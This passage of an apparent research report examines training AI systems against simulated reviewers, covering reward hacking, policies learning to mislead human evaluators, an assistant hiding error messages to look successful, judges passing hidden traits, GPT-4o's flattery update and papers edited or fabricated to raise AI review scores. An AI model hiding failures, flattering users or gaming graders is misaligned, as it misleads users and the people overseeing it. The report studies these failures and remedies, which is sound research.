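| Noticing a trick | Usually needs retraining or new instructions | Possible at any time, but often fails | Mostly indirect evidence |
| Strange outputs | Sometimes scores them very highly | Usually rejects obvious nonsense | Evidence |
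| Errors that training rewards | The reviewer's and its own | The reviewer's | Argument, with some experimental support |

The cleanest test would be to train the same policy once on people's verdicts and once on predictions of those verdicts, then check both resulting policies against the truth. Researchers seem not to have run this test. Ye and Benton compared direct training with training on predictions, but their expert was a language model and their tasks had no answer key.

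The number of verdicts affects which exploits a policy can find. Suppose one output in a thousand contains a trick that always wins approval. A person who reviews 900 outputs has a 41% chance of never seeing it, and a single approval would barely change the policy. Among 100,000 outputs, the trick would appear about 100 times even before training made it more common. A policy that gets few verdicts is therefore less likely to learn rare exploits, but it also learns less about what the reviewer wants.

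People are less consistent than a fixed reward model. Christiano and colleagues compared training on people's choices between clips with training on the choices of a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On most of the Atari games they tested, people's choices worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer of the program's choices. They suggest this was because people made mistakes, different contractors judged differently, and labels arrived at an uneven rate. On a few tasks, training on people's choices worked better because people rewarded partial progress that the official score ignored.

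A reward model averages out much of this variation, which helps the policy learn people's preferences but also their small biases. Suppose people accept 50% of plain answers and 55% of equally good answers that begin with a compliment. Each verdict is only yes or no, so it would take about 800 verdicts on each kind of answer for the difference to reach two standard errors. A simulated reviewer that has learned both rates gives the plain answer 0.50 and the complimentary one 0.55 every time. If all else is equal, the bias shows up in a single group of answers, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation then makes the small difference count as much as a large one. This argument rests on arithmetic, and an experiment would be needed to measure how much the effect matters in practice.

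### Can a person notice the trick?

A person who spots a trick halfway through training can reject it from then on, whereas a reward model will keep rewarding it until developers retrain the model. It is less clear whether people do spot tricks.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to evaluate GPT-4's answers and told them the model was usually, but not always, right. In one of two studies, people became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped people when its own answer was wrong, but did not improve their accuracy overall.

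This result shows that giving reviewers a chance to check an answer isn't enough to make them more skeptical of mistakes. But the participants weren't supervising a policy in training, so we can't tell whether they would have recognized a trick by the hundredth time they saw it.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, looked at how people's opinions of a language model change with use. They gave 162 people one of six models, along with a flattering, unflattering or accurate description of it. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their impressions changed, but the quality of their finished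 work did not.

These were impressions of a whole model, not verdicts on individual outputs. Still, they suggest that people do change their minds, but slowly and partly for reasons unrelated to quality. The study also shows that people's judgments depend on information outside the output, such as the model's reputation. A reward model that is given only the output can't reproduce that influence.

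The contrast is weaker for LLM judges, since developers can change their instructions without retraining them. But new instructions don't always solve the problem. Liu and colleagues rewrote their gold judge's instructions several times after seeing the fake-refusal trick, and the trick still worked.

People have a clearer advantage with strange outputs. Human readers were not fooled by the garbled summaries that Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scored highly, and few people would accept a single symbol as the solution to a mathematics problem. People have more trouble with outputs that look ordinary but take a long time to check. They can also struggle when they lack context. In Christiano and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on people's choices between short clips never got past the first level of the game Q*bert, possibly because the clips were confusing.

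### Endless rallies and a fake grasp

The remaining point in the comparison is whose errors training rewards. Using the terms from the start of the report:

reward from a person = truth + reviewer error

reward from a simulated reviewer = truth + reviewer error + prediction error

Two failures in the 2017 work show why the distinction matters. In an experiment on the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues fitted one reward model only to comparisons from the start of training and updated another throughout. A program that knew the true score made the comparisons, so reviewer error could not have affected the results.

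With the fixed reward model, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept the ball in play indefinitely by repeating the same sequence of moves. The reward model had learned only part of what the score measured, and it had no data on the situations the policy later reached. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training instead of only at the beginning.

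The other failure involved a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI, the robot fooled the evaluators by holding its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle but wasn't one. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

The robot hand isn't a case of purely direct feedback, because the system trained its policy through a reward model. But the people who compared the clips were fooled themselves, so more of their verdicts would have strengthened the exploit. Correcting it required giving them a better view of the hand, rather than collecting fresh verdicts as with the Pong policy. OpenAI's example is an anecdote and doesn't show how often such tricks appeared.

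### Training against a simulation, then fooling people

Wen and colleagues trained policies against automatic rewards meant to imitate human evaluators, then measured how often real people accepted the policies' wrong answers.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained one version against a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, the reward was the two-test rule described earlier, which predicted one student's verdicts almost as well as another student's verdicts did.

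Thirty-five people reviewed the reading outputs, and ten students reviewed the programming outputs. They didn't know whether an output was produced before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | False-positive rate before and after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to this task | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
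| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The false-positive rates include only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increases of about 24 and 18 percentage points don't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

The reviewers were no less careful with the trained policies' outputs. For reading questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after the policy was trained. For programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But in the three set-ups, 71%, 76% and 90% of reviewers made more mistakes after the policies were trained. The programming result is only just statistically significant, partly because there were so few reviewers.

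After training, the programming policy could write wrong programs that passed all three to five of a reviewer's tests, even though it had never seen those tests. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the reviewer's first test. In one example, only the trained policy's program passed every test the reviewer tried, although it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained policy's program passed 58.3%.

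The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so reviewers relied more on testing. In the reading task, the trained policies invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often when arguing for a wrong answer.

As a check, Wen and colleagues trained policies on correctness itself and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the imitation rewards. This suggests that those rewards, rather than training in general, caused most of the earlier increase.

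The programming rule relied on a few simple tests, as the students did, so an exploit that worked on the rule had a good chance of working on the students too. Asking people for fresh verdicts, the usual remedy for overoptimization, would have helped less here because people were making the same mistake as the rule.

### Did the reading policy see the passage?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the original paper's evidence is mostly not valid. They examined its code and found that training cut the text the policy received to about 480 tokens, although the full passages averaged about 5,000. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that about 86% to 88% didn't contain enough information to answer the questions.

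The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, without the passage, so they had little basis for rewarding correctness. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits. Its table of training data does list the inputs without a passage, but few readers would infer from that how little information the policy had.

Under these conditions, a policy can hardly earn more reward than it would by guessing and arguing well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original experiment with the general reward model, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

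They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains most of the improvement in accuracy.

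Wen and colleagues reply in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argue that many developers also have to shorten inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates a reviewer who doesn't have time to check a long text.

That reasonably describes some reviewers, but the people in the study could consult the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. That description also doesn't explain why the policy should be unable to read the passage it was answering questions about. The reading result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give the policy what it needs to answer.

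The human measurements remain valid for the policies that people judged, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also tested only the general reward model. Their improved policy made fewer mistakes, but some of those that remained may have become more convincing.

But reviewers might still accept fewer wrong answers overall, even if they caught a smaller share of them. If reviewers' false-positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while the accuracy of the answers rose from 49% to 72%, the share of answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% to 20%.

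The programming experiment had milder versions of the same problem. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the policy's input limit, and its programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. That result is now the better evidence that an exploit found against a simulation can mislead real reviewers, though the experiment used ten students and a hand-written rule instead of a learned reward model.

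### When people see only part of what happened

A careful, rational reviewer can still reward a bad outcome. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes reviewers who see only part of what a policy did and have to guess the rest. In its main example, an AI assistant installing software for a user can hide error messages by sending them to a part of the system that discards them.

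The reviewer in their model considers everything that could have produced what they saw and averages the true scores of those possibilities, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

apparent score = sum over possible events of (reviewer's probability that it happened × its true score)

The reviewer then chooses between two outcomes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using apparent scores instead of true ones. Lang and colleagues assume that the reviewer always sees the same thing after the same events. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then learns the apparent scores, up to a constant, and trains the policy to maximize them.

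Suppose a failed installation has a true score of −5 and leaving the computer untouched scores 0. If the assistant leaves the error message visible, the reviewer gives the failure its true score. If it hides the message, the reviewer sees a clean log and thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing went wrong, so the apparent score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. The reviewer then prefers the hidden failure to the visible one with 98% probability, although the two are equally bad.

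Giving the reward model the complete log wouldn't fix this. The log would include the hidden error, but the model would still learn to predict people's preference for failures whose errors are hidden, because its training labels reflect that preference.

Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of feedback produces at least one of two failures whenever the policy that looks best to the reviewer is not truly the best one. The argument starts from an identity that holds for every outcome:

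apparent score = true score + overestimate − underestimate

Only one of the last two terms can be above zero for any given outcome. Now compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is truly best. Taking averages over each policy's outcomes and rearranging gives

increase in overestimation + decrease in underestimation = gain in apparent score + loss in true score

The right side is positive because the policy that looks best is actually worse than the best policy. So the reviewer must overestimate the policy that looks best more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both.

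Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. In the AXRP podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, compares it to a child who sweeps dirt under the couch instead of cleaning the room. The definition requires only that training reinforce behavior that leaves the reviewer with a better impression than the facts justify. The policy doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone or understand what the reviewer believes.

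Overjustification occurs when a policy reduces underestimation at the expense of the real task. Emmons's example is a child who keeps carrying a broom through the living room so that their parents can see them cleaning. The cleaning takes longer, and the child interrupts the parents' television. An assistant could fill its log with unwanted detail to prove that it is working.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, points out that overjustification may not be entirely bad. Developers who are worried about what an AI system is doing might accept slower work in return for better information about it. Overjustification counts as a failure under the theory because the theory's measure of performance covers only the original task.

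The proof holds whether the verdicts come from people or from a model that predicts them accurately. But people can become suspicious. Suppose the reviewer in the software example learns about the trick and comes to think that 90% of clean logs hide a failure. The apparent score of a clean log falls to −4.5, and the reviewer prefers a hidden failure to a visible one only 62% of the time. A reward model fitted to the old verdicts would keep predicting the old rate of 98% until developers updated it.

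Even the suspicious reviewer slightly favors hiding the error, because a clean log might mean that nothing went wrong, while a visible error shows that something did. This preference would reverse only if the reviewer penalized concealment itself. Lang and colleagues show that a reviewer who knew the policy's exact behavior and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average, but they consider that case unrealistic.

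Developers might also correct for the reviewer's limited view if they knew what the reviewer assumes about the unseen parts. Lang and colleagues find that this would sometimes recover the true scores, but in other cases several sets of scores would fit the verdicts equally well.

In a forum post about their paper, the researchers call Wen and colleagues' study the work most closely related to their own. The student programmers in that study could read and run each program, but they didn't see how it behaved on the harder tests. A program that passed their simple tests could look correct to them, much as a clean log can make an AI's work look correct to a reviewer.

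### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

Model judges can also influence a policy in a way that human reviewers probably can't. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) showed that a judge's preference can pass to a policy through scores alone, even when the scored outputs have nothing to do with that preference.

The policies were two small language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. They wrote lists of numbers or made-up words, and a judge scored each list by how likely it would be to write that list itself. The judge was a copy of the same base model that the researchers had prompted or fine-tuned to favor a particular animal. The policy never saw the judge's instructions or any text from the judge, and the lists weren't allowed to include the animal's name.

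Kim and Choi trained each policy for 80 steps with GRPO. They repeated the training from the same starting point with a judge that preferred another animal, and compared how much each policy had come to favor each animal. This excluded changes that would have happened under either judge, such as learning the format of the lists.

Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of policy, type of list, pair of animals and method of giving the judge its preference. Two failed an initial check. In 17 of the other 46, the policy's preferences clearly moved toward the judge's animal, and some of these policies had written only numbers. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

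The explanation resembles the earlier account of why agreement between a grader and an expert predicts gains. Roughly,

change in the policy's preference = step size × average of (judge's advantage × link between the list and the preference)

The link is how much more likely the policy would be to write a given list if it liked the animal slightly more. A judge that loved elephants tended to favor made-up words that shared letters with "elephant". When the lists contained numbers, the judge favored somewhat larger or smaller ones depending on the animal. If the policy has the same associations, learning to write these lists also nudges it toward liking the animal.

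Judges from another model family also scored lists differently depending on their favorite animal, but the lists they favored weren't linked to that animal in the policy. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from these judges. People share even fewer of a language model's internal associations, so their hidden preferences probably wouldn't pass to a policy this way, but the experiment didn't include human judges.

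The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several of the combinations with a clear effect, the policy's direct answers about its favorite animal hardly changed. Kim and Choi also tested judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these tendencies carried over to the policy's answers.

None of these judges predicted a person's verdicts, and scoring a list by its likelihood is different from predicting approval. But a simulated reviewer and a policy often start from the same model, as they did in Ye and Benton's experiments. If such a grader has a trait that affects its scores only slightly, a person who checks each of the policy's outputs may find nothing wrong. In Kim and Choi's experiment, the judge's trait showed in which lists of numbers it preferred, and the policy's changed preference appeared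 only when the researchers asked it about animals.

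## What has happened where predicted approval is already a target?

Predicted approval is already used outside the laboratory to train chat assistants and write public fact-checks. In the best-documented failure, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users, and people who tried the update before launch had liked it. The other cases are harder to judge because most available results also measure approval, not whether the work was right.

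| Setting | Whose verdict matters | What people adjust to win it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | Users who rate answers | The model that writes the answers |
| Fact-checking notes on X | Volunteers who rate notes | Which posts get a note, and what it says |
| Code review | Maintainers who accept or reject changes | Coding models, and the choice between them |
| Scientific papers | Conference reviewers | The text of the paper |

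### A chat assistant that pleased its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

OpenAI's fullest explanation is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The post doesn't describe how these ratings became a reward, but OpenAI presumably fitted a reward model to them, as companies usually do.

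The new signal was one of several changes, including others involving the model's memory of past conversations and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changing only the weights in a combined reward can make it start rewarding flattery. Suppose a flattering sentence lowers the primary reward by 0.2 and raises predicted user approval by 0.5. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.9 and approval a weight of 0.1, flattery changes the total by −0.18 + 0.05 = −0.13, so training makes it rarer. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.12 + 0.20 = +0.08, so training makes it more common. These numbers are invented because the post gives no weights.

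Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage with those of other users. The results were good, but these users were judging by much the same standard as the new reward, so their approval couldn't show that the standard favored flattery.

The warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who judge whether a model's behavior fits the company's published principles. Some of them said that the update "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had liked the model, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

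In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is still a kind of approval, but users would give it after seeing some of the consequences of the advice.

The episode is good evidence that people can miss a serious fault in a model they approve of, but much weaker evidence about how much of the fault came from the ratings. OpenAI made several changes at once, and its account doesn't include a version of the update trained without the ratings signal.

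### Fact-checks written for approval

In Community Notes, a system on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone sees.

The algorithm looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core formula, which in words is

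predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm fits these values to all the ratings, attributing as much as it can to viewpoint and slant. A note appears publicly only if its helpfulness value is high enough.

Suppose the overall average is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (a value of 0), and their viewpoints are either −0.5 or +0.5. A partisan note with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a slant of 0.8 gets 0.9 from one side and 0.1 from the other. A neutral note with a helpfulness of 0.4 gets 0.7 from everyone. If eight of ten raters are on the side that likes the partisan note, that note has the higher average rating, 0.74 against 0.70, but the neutral note has the higher helpfulness score.

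This rule makes it much harder to succeed by flattering one political camp. It protects less against weaknesses that both camps share, such as trusting a calmly worded note whose source doesn't support its claim.

Li and colleagues, who include members of the Community Notes team, proposed letting AI systems write notes while people still did all the rating. They also suggested training the AI writers against a simulated reviewer, a reward model that would predict how different types of users would rate a note. The system would combine these predictions into an expected helpfulness score and use that score as the reward.

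They warned that such training could lead to helpfulness hacking, their term for producing "persuasive but inaccurate notes". The risk could grow as models get better at assembling seemingly solid evidence for nearly any claim. They also expected simply maximizing the predicted score to make notes bland and similar.

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the most active one, the Community Writer, which the Community Notes team built. It uses predictions of raters' verdicts at almost every stage:

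1. One model predicts which posts will end up with a note that raters find helpful.
2. Two versions of the language model Grok each write up to three notes on a post. One version has had extra training on Community Notes data.
3. A small model called ClaimOpinion, which learned from past ratings, picks the best note from each version.
4. Other models reject notes that seem unlikely to win approval.
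5. After submission, another model watches the real ratings and deletes notes that are likely to fail.

The third step is best-of-n selection with n no higher than 3. Its KL divergence is at most 0.43 by the earlier formula, which is very light optimization compared with the laboratory experiments. The extra training of Grok could apply far more optimization pressure.

X's rules put similar pressure on anyone who runs an AI writer. The number of notes a writer may submit depends on its recent hit rate:

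hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all its notes

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Among notes with enough ratings to judge, human writers average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful, which would be a hit rate of 1.4%. To write notes at scale, an AI writer therefore has to win approval much more reliably than people do.

By that standard the Community Writer has done very well. In June 2026 it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X displayed, while using 22% of the ratings. It got about 3.8 times as many notes displayed per rating as all other writers combined. Some of this advantage comes from choosing promising posts and deleting failing notes early, so the advantage doesn't measure writing quality alone.

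AI writers also seem to have increased the supply of notes. The number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since they arrived, and 42% of posts with a displayed note have only AI notes. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI writing adds to human writing. But people may not bother to write a note when an AI system has already proposed one, so some posts with only AI notes might otherwise have had a human note.

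In an outside test that compared the notes themselves more closely, Li and Bakker (2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used about 108,000 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political center scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage shrank toward both political extremes, and faster on the right.

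Yet X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones, probably in large part because of timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes often came later and had fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes). The algorithm pulls a note's score toward zero when it has few ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would be displayed was not statistically significant.

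Raters also described the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced. Those are good qualities in a fact-check, but a note that successfully gamed the helpfulness ratings would appear to have them too. These comparisons measure approval, so a note that misled everyone would count as a success.

Some evidence suggests that approval and accuracy used to go together. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But that study predates the AI writers, and the simulated reviewers in earlier experiments also predicted quality well until a policy was trained against them. A direct test would have independent fact-checkers, who don't know who wrote each note, compare the accuracy of notes displayed before and after AI writers began learning from the ratings.

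### Code that a maintainer would merge

When someone proposes a change to an open-source project, the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the shared code. Most coding benchmarks check only whether a change passes some tests. Maintainers also care whether it's readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark meant to predict the maintainers' decision. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

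More than 20 maintainers turned their own judgment into grading criteria, and spent over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. The rest, such as readability, only raise or lower the score of a solution that passes. The graders combine several methods:

- Ordinary tests check what the code does. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to details such as the function names in the solution, so that a good solution doesn't fail over trivial differences.
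- The tests that the AI wrote must fail on the original, broken code. A test that passes there hasn't detected the problem.
- Automatic limits control which files and how many lines the AI may change.
- An LLM judge grades code quality against written instructions.

This design is harder to exploit than a single predicted score, because a coding model that learned to get high scores from the LLM judge would still have to pass the other checks.

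Cognition also tried to find exploits before releasing the benchmark. Each task's author played a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. Devin looked for further tricks. The author then wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject it, and four solutions of different quality to check that their scores were properly spread out.

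Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than a leading benchmark, though their post applies this figure to false positives in one place and all grading errors in another. They don't report how often the finished graders agree with maintainers' decisions on new solutions. The maintainers wrote the criteria, which is a good reason to expect agreement, but people don't always follow their own written rules.

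A maintainer may refuse code that works. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all warnings through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was the same, but the first line could be separated from the rest if someone later changed where the function sends its text. The maintainer had made this grounds for rejection, so the solution failed.

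Maintainers also merge code with faults. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, Cognition checked its reference solutions more strictly, including those taken from changes that maintainers had already merged. The checks often turned up subtle edge cases, and an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one project's merged code. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution now differs from the change that the maintainers merged. A solution can differ for reasons other than a fault in the merged code, so this figure isn't an error rate. But a grader that perfectly reproduced the original merge decisions would have accepted the vulnerability.

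The new version therefore aims at a corrected verdict rather than the maintainers' original one. It has 43% more blockers, many of them about thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighboring code, the AI should fix both.

Scores fell when Cognition introduced the stricter version. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Cognition's own model, SWE-2, went from 50.0% to 23.9%. A fall that large might suggest that SWE-2 had learned to exploit the old graders. But Cognition made SWE-2 by further training an open-weight model, Kimi K3, whose score fell by just as much:

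| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Gain from Cognition's training | 5.8 points | 6.2 points |

The gain from the extra training carried over in full to the stricter graders. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) also reports a gain of 5.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of different tasks. The reward in training was task success minus a penalty for cost, and Cognition used earlier versions of SWE-2 to make its automatic checks harder to fool.

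These results suggest that SWE-2 really got better at programming. They are less informative about training against predicted merge decisions, because Cognition presents FrontierCode as a test for comparing models, not as a reward. The two versions of the benchmark also use largely the same methods, so an exploit that worked on both would look like a real gain. Maintainers would have to review SWE-2's changes themselves to rule out such an exploit.

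### Papers revised to please an AI reviewer

In the largest trial of AI peer review so far, the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI-written review alongside the human ones. The Alignment journal, a planned journal for AI alignment research, summarizes the trial on its development blog. The AI reviews were clearly labeled and contained no score or recommendation to accept or reject, so authors had no predicted verdict to aim for.

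The conference collected 5,834 survey responses, and respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine aspects of quality. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to find, and 49% said it had missed problems that people would catch. Only 14% said it had changed their own evaluation.

These are opinions about the reviews, and a review can impress people without being right. When Kim and colleagues had scientists check individual criticisms, the AI reviewers made more incorrect ones than each paper's top-rated human reviewer, even though the best AI reviewer did better overall. Most of these errors came from knowing too little about a subfield's methods, losing track of long documents, and exaggerating minor problems.

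An AI reviewer that does give a score can become a target. To test this, Hatzel and colleagues used an open-weight model, Qwen3.6, to review papers from their computational linguistics sample. A language model then revised each paper in response to its review, and the process repeated ten times. They compared three sets of editing instructions with simply scoring the unedited paper again:

| Instructions for editing | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell |
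|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Improve the paper, with no explicit limits | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Superficial changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Anything that might help, including fabrication | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Much of the movement in scores is chance. About a quarter of the scores rose even with no changes to the paper (first row). Superficial editing raised scores in another 9% of papers and made falls less common. It worked better on papers the conference had rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

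Letting the model fabricate helped less than Hatzel and colleagues expected. The model mostly added descriptions of extra experiments and comparisons, whether or not anyone had carried them out. The average improvement was about half that from superficial changes. The researchers suggest that the additions contradicted other parts of the papers, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing more dramatic results.

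Baumann and colleagues had reported much larger gains from repeated revision. Hatzel and colleagues point out that the instructions in that work may have encouraged substantial changes, so some of the papers could really have improved. Hatzel and colleagues found only a very small effect when they used similar instructions without the parts that invited such changes.

The researchers didn't show the revised papers to human reviewers or other AI models, so we don't know whether either would have given them higher scores. Superficial edits can make a paper clearer, which may deserve a slightly better score, but they don't make its experiments sounder. Invented experiments make a paper less sound, yet scores rose more often after instructions to fabricate than when papers were left unedited.

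An author could also benefit from chance by keeping whichever draft scored highest. When the same model reviewed each unedited paper three times with the same prompt, at least one score differed for 37% of papers. A lucky score would probably not repeat when the conference reviewed the paper, but a real exploit would keep working as long as the conference used a similar reviewer.

Hatzel and colleagues consider it practically impossible to get human reviews of edited papers under real conference conditions. A conference could come close by adapting the NeurIPS experiment with two committees. One committee would review the original of each paper, and the other would review a version revised to raise an AI reviewer's score. The difference between the committees' scores, averaged over many papers, would show whether the revisions also raised human reviewers' scores.

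## What keeps a simulated reviewer tied to the truth?

A simulated reviewer can reliably track the truth only if it uses information besides human reviewers' verdicts, such as an independent answer to the same question or the outcome of following the advice. Several common remedies only reduce the error in predicting those verdicts, so a policy can still earn reward for answers that fool human reviewers.

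| Remedy | Error it addresses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on how far the policy moves | Prediction error | A starting policy worth staying near |
| Ensemble of reward models | Prediction error | Models that make different mistakes |
| New verdicts on the policy's latest outputs | Prediction error | More of the reviewer's time |
| Judge that answers first | Reviewer error | A judge that can do the task, and answers it can compare |
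| Model of the reviewer's beliefs | Reviewer error | Knowledge of what the reviewer noticed |
| Verdict after the outcome | Reviewer error | An outcome that someone knows or can simulate well |
| Critic | Reviewer error | A critic that spots mistakes better than the judge |
| Random audit | Measures errors without correcting them | An auditor more reliable than the evaluator under test |

### Limits on how far the policy may move

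A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where the simulated reviewer's predictions are most reliable. The penalty applies to exploits and improvements alike, so a strong one limits both.

It can also fail when the simulated reviewer occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are too common, some policies can earn unlimited predicted reward while being no better than the starting policy.

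Suppose one output in a million gets a score that is 1,000 points too high. A policy that learns to produce it 1% of the time raises its average predicted score by about 10 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, because the other 99% of its outputs haven't changed, so a penalty on divergence would hardly discourage this.

Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found that the errors looked light-tailed, so the extreme case may not apply to those models. They warn that future reward models could be different.

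### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, another may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each with different random starting values and a different data order. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

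Suppose four of the models give a garbled answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 9, while all five give an honest answer 2. The garbled answer has the higher average, 2.6 against 2. Using the lowest score instead favors the honest answer, 2 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favors it, because the garbled answer drops to −2.5 while the honest one stays at 2.

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as the gold judge. In some runs, they also flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when labels were flipped. Final gold scores were higher than with single reward models, by about 30% on clean labels and about 75% on flipped ones.

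Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimization, which lowered the policy's final score. The ensemble took only modest extra compute, since the researchers only had to fine-tune and run five copies of a small model.

Later results were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and trained five reward models from each one. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on both summaries and chat, two built from different pretrained models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

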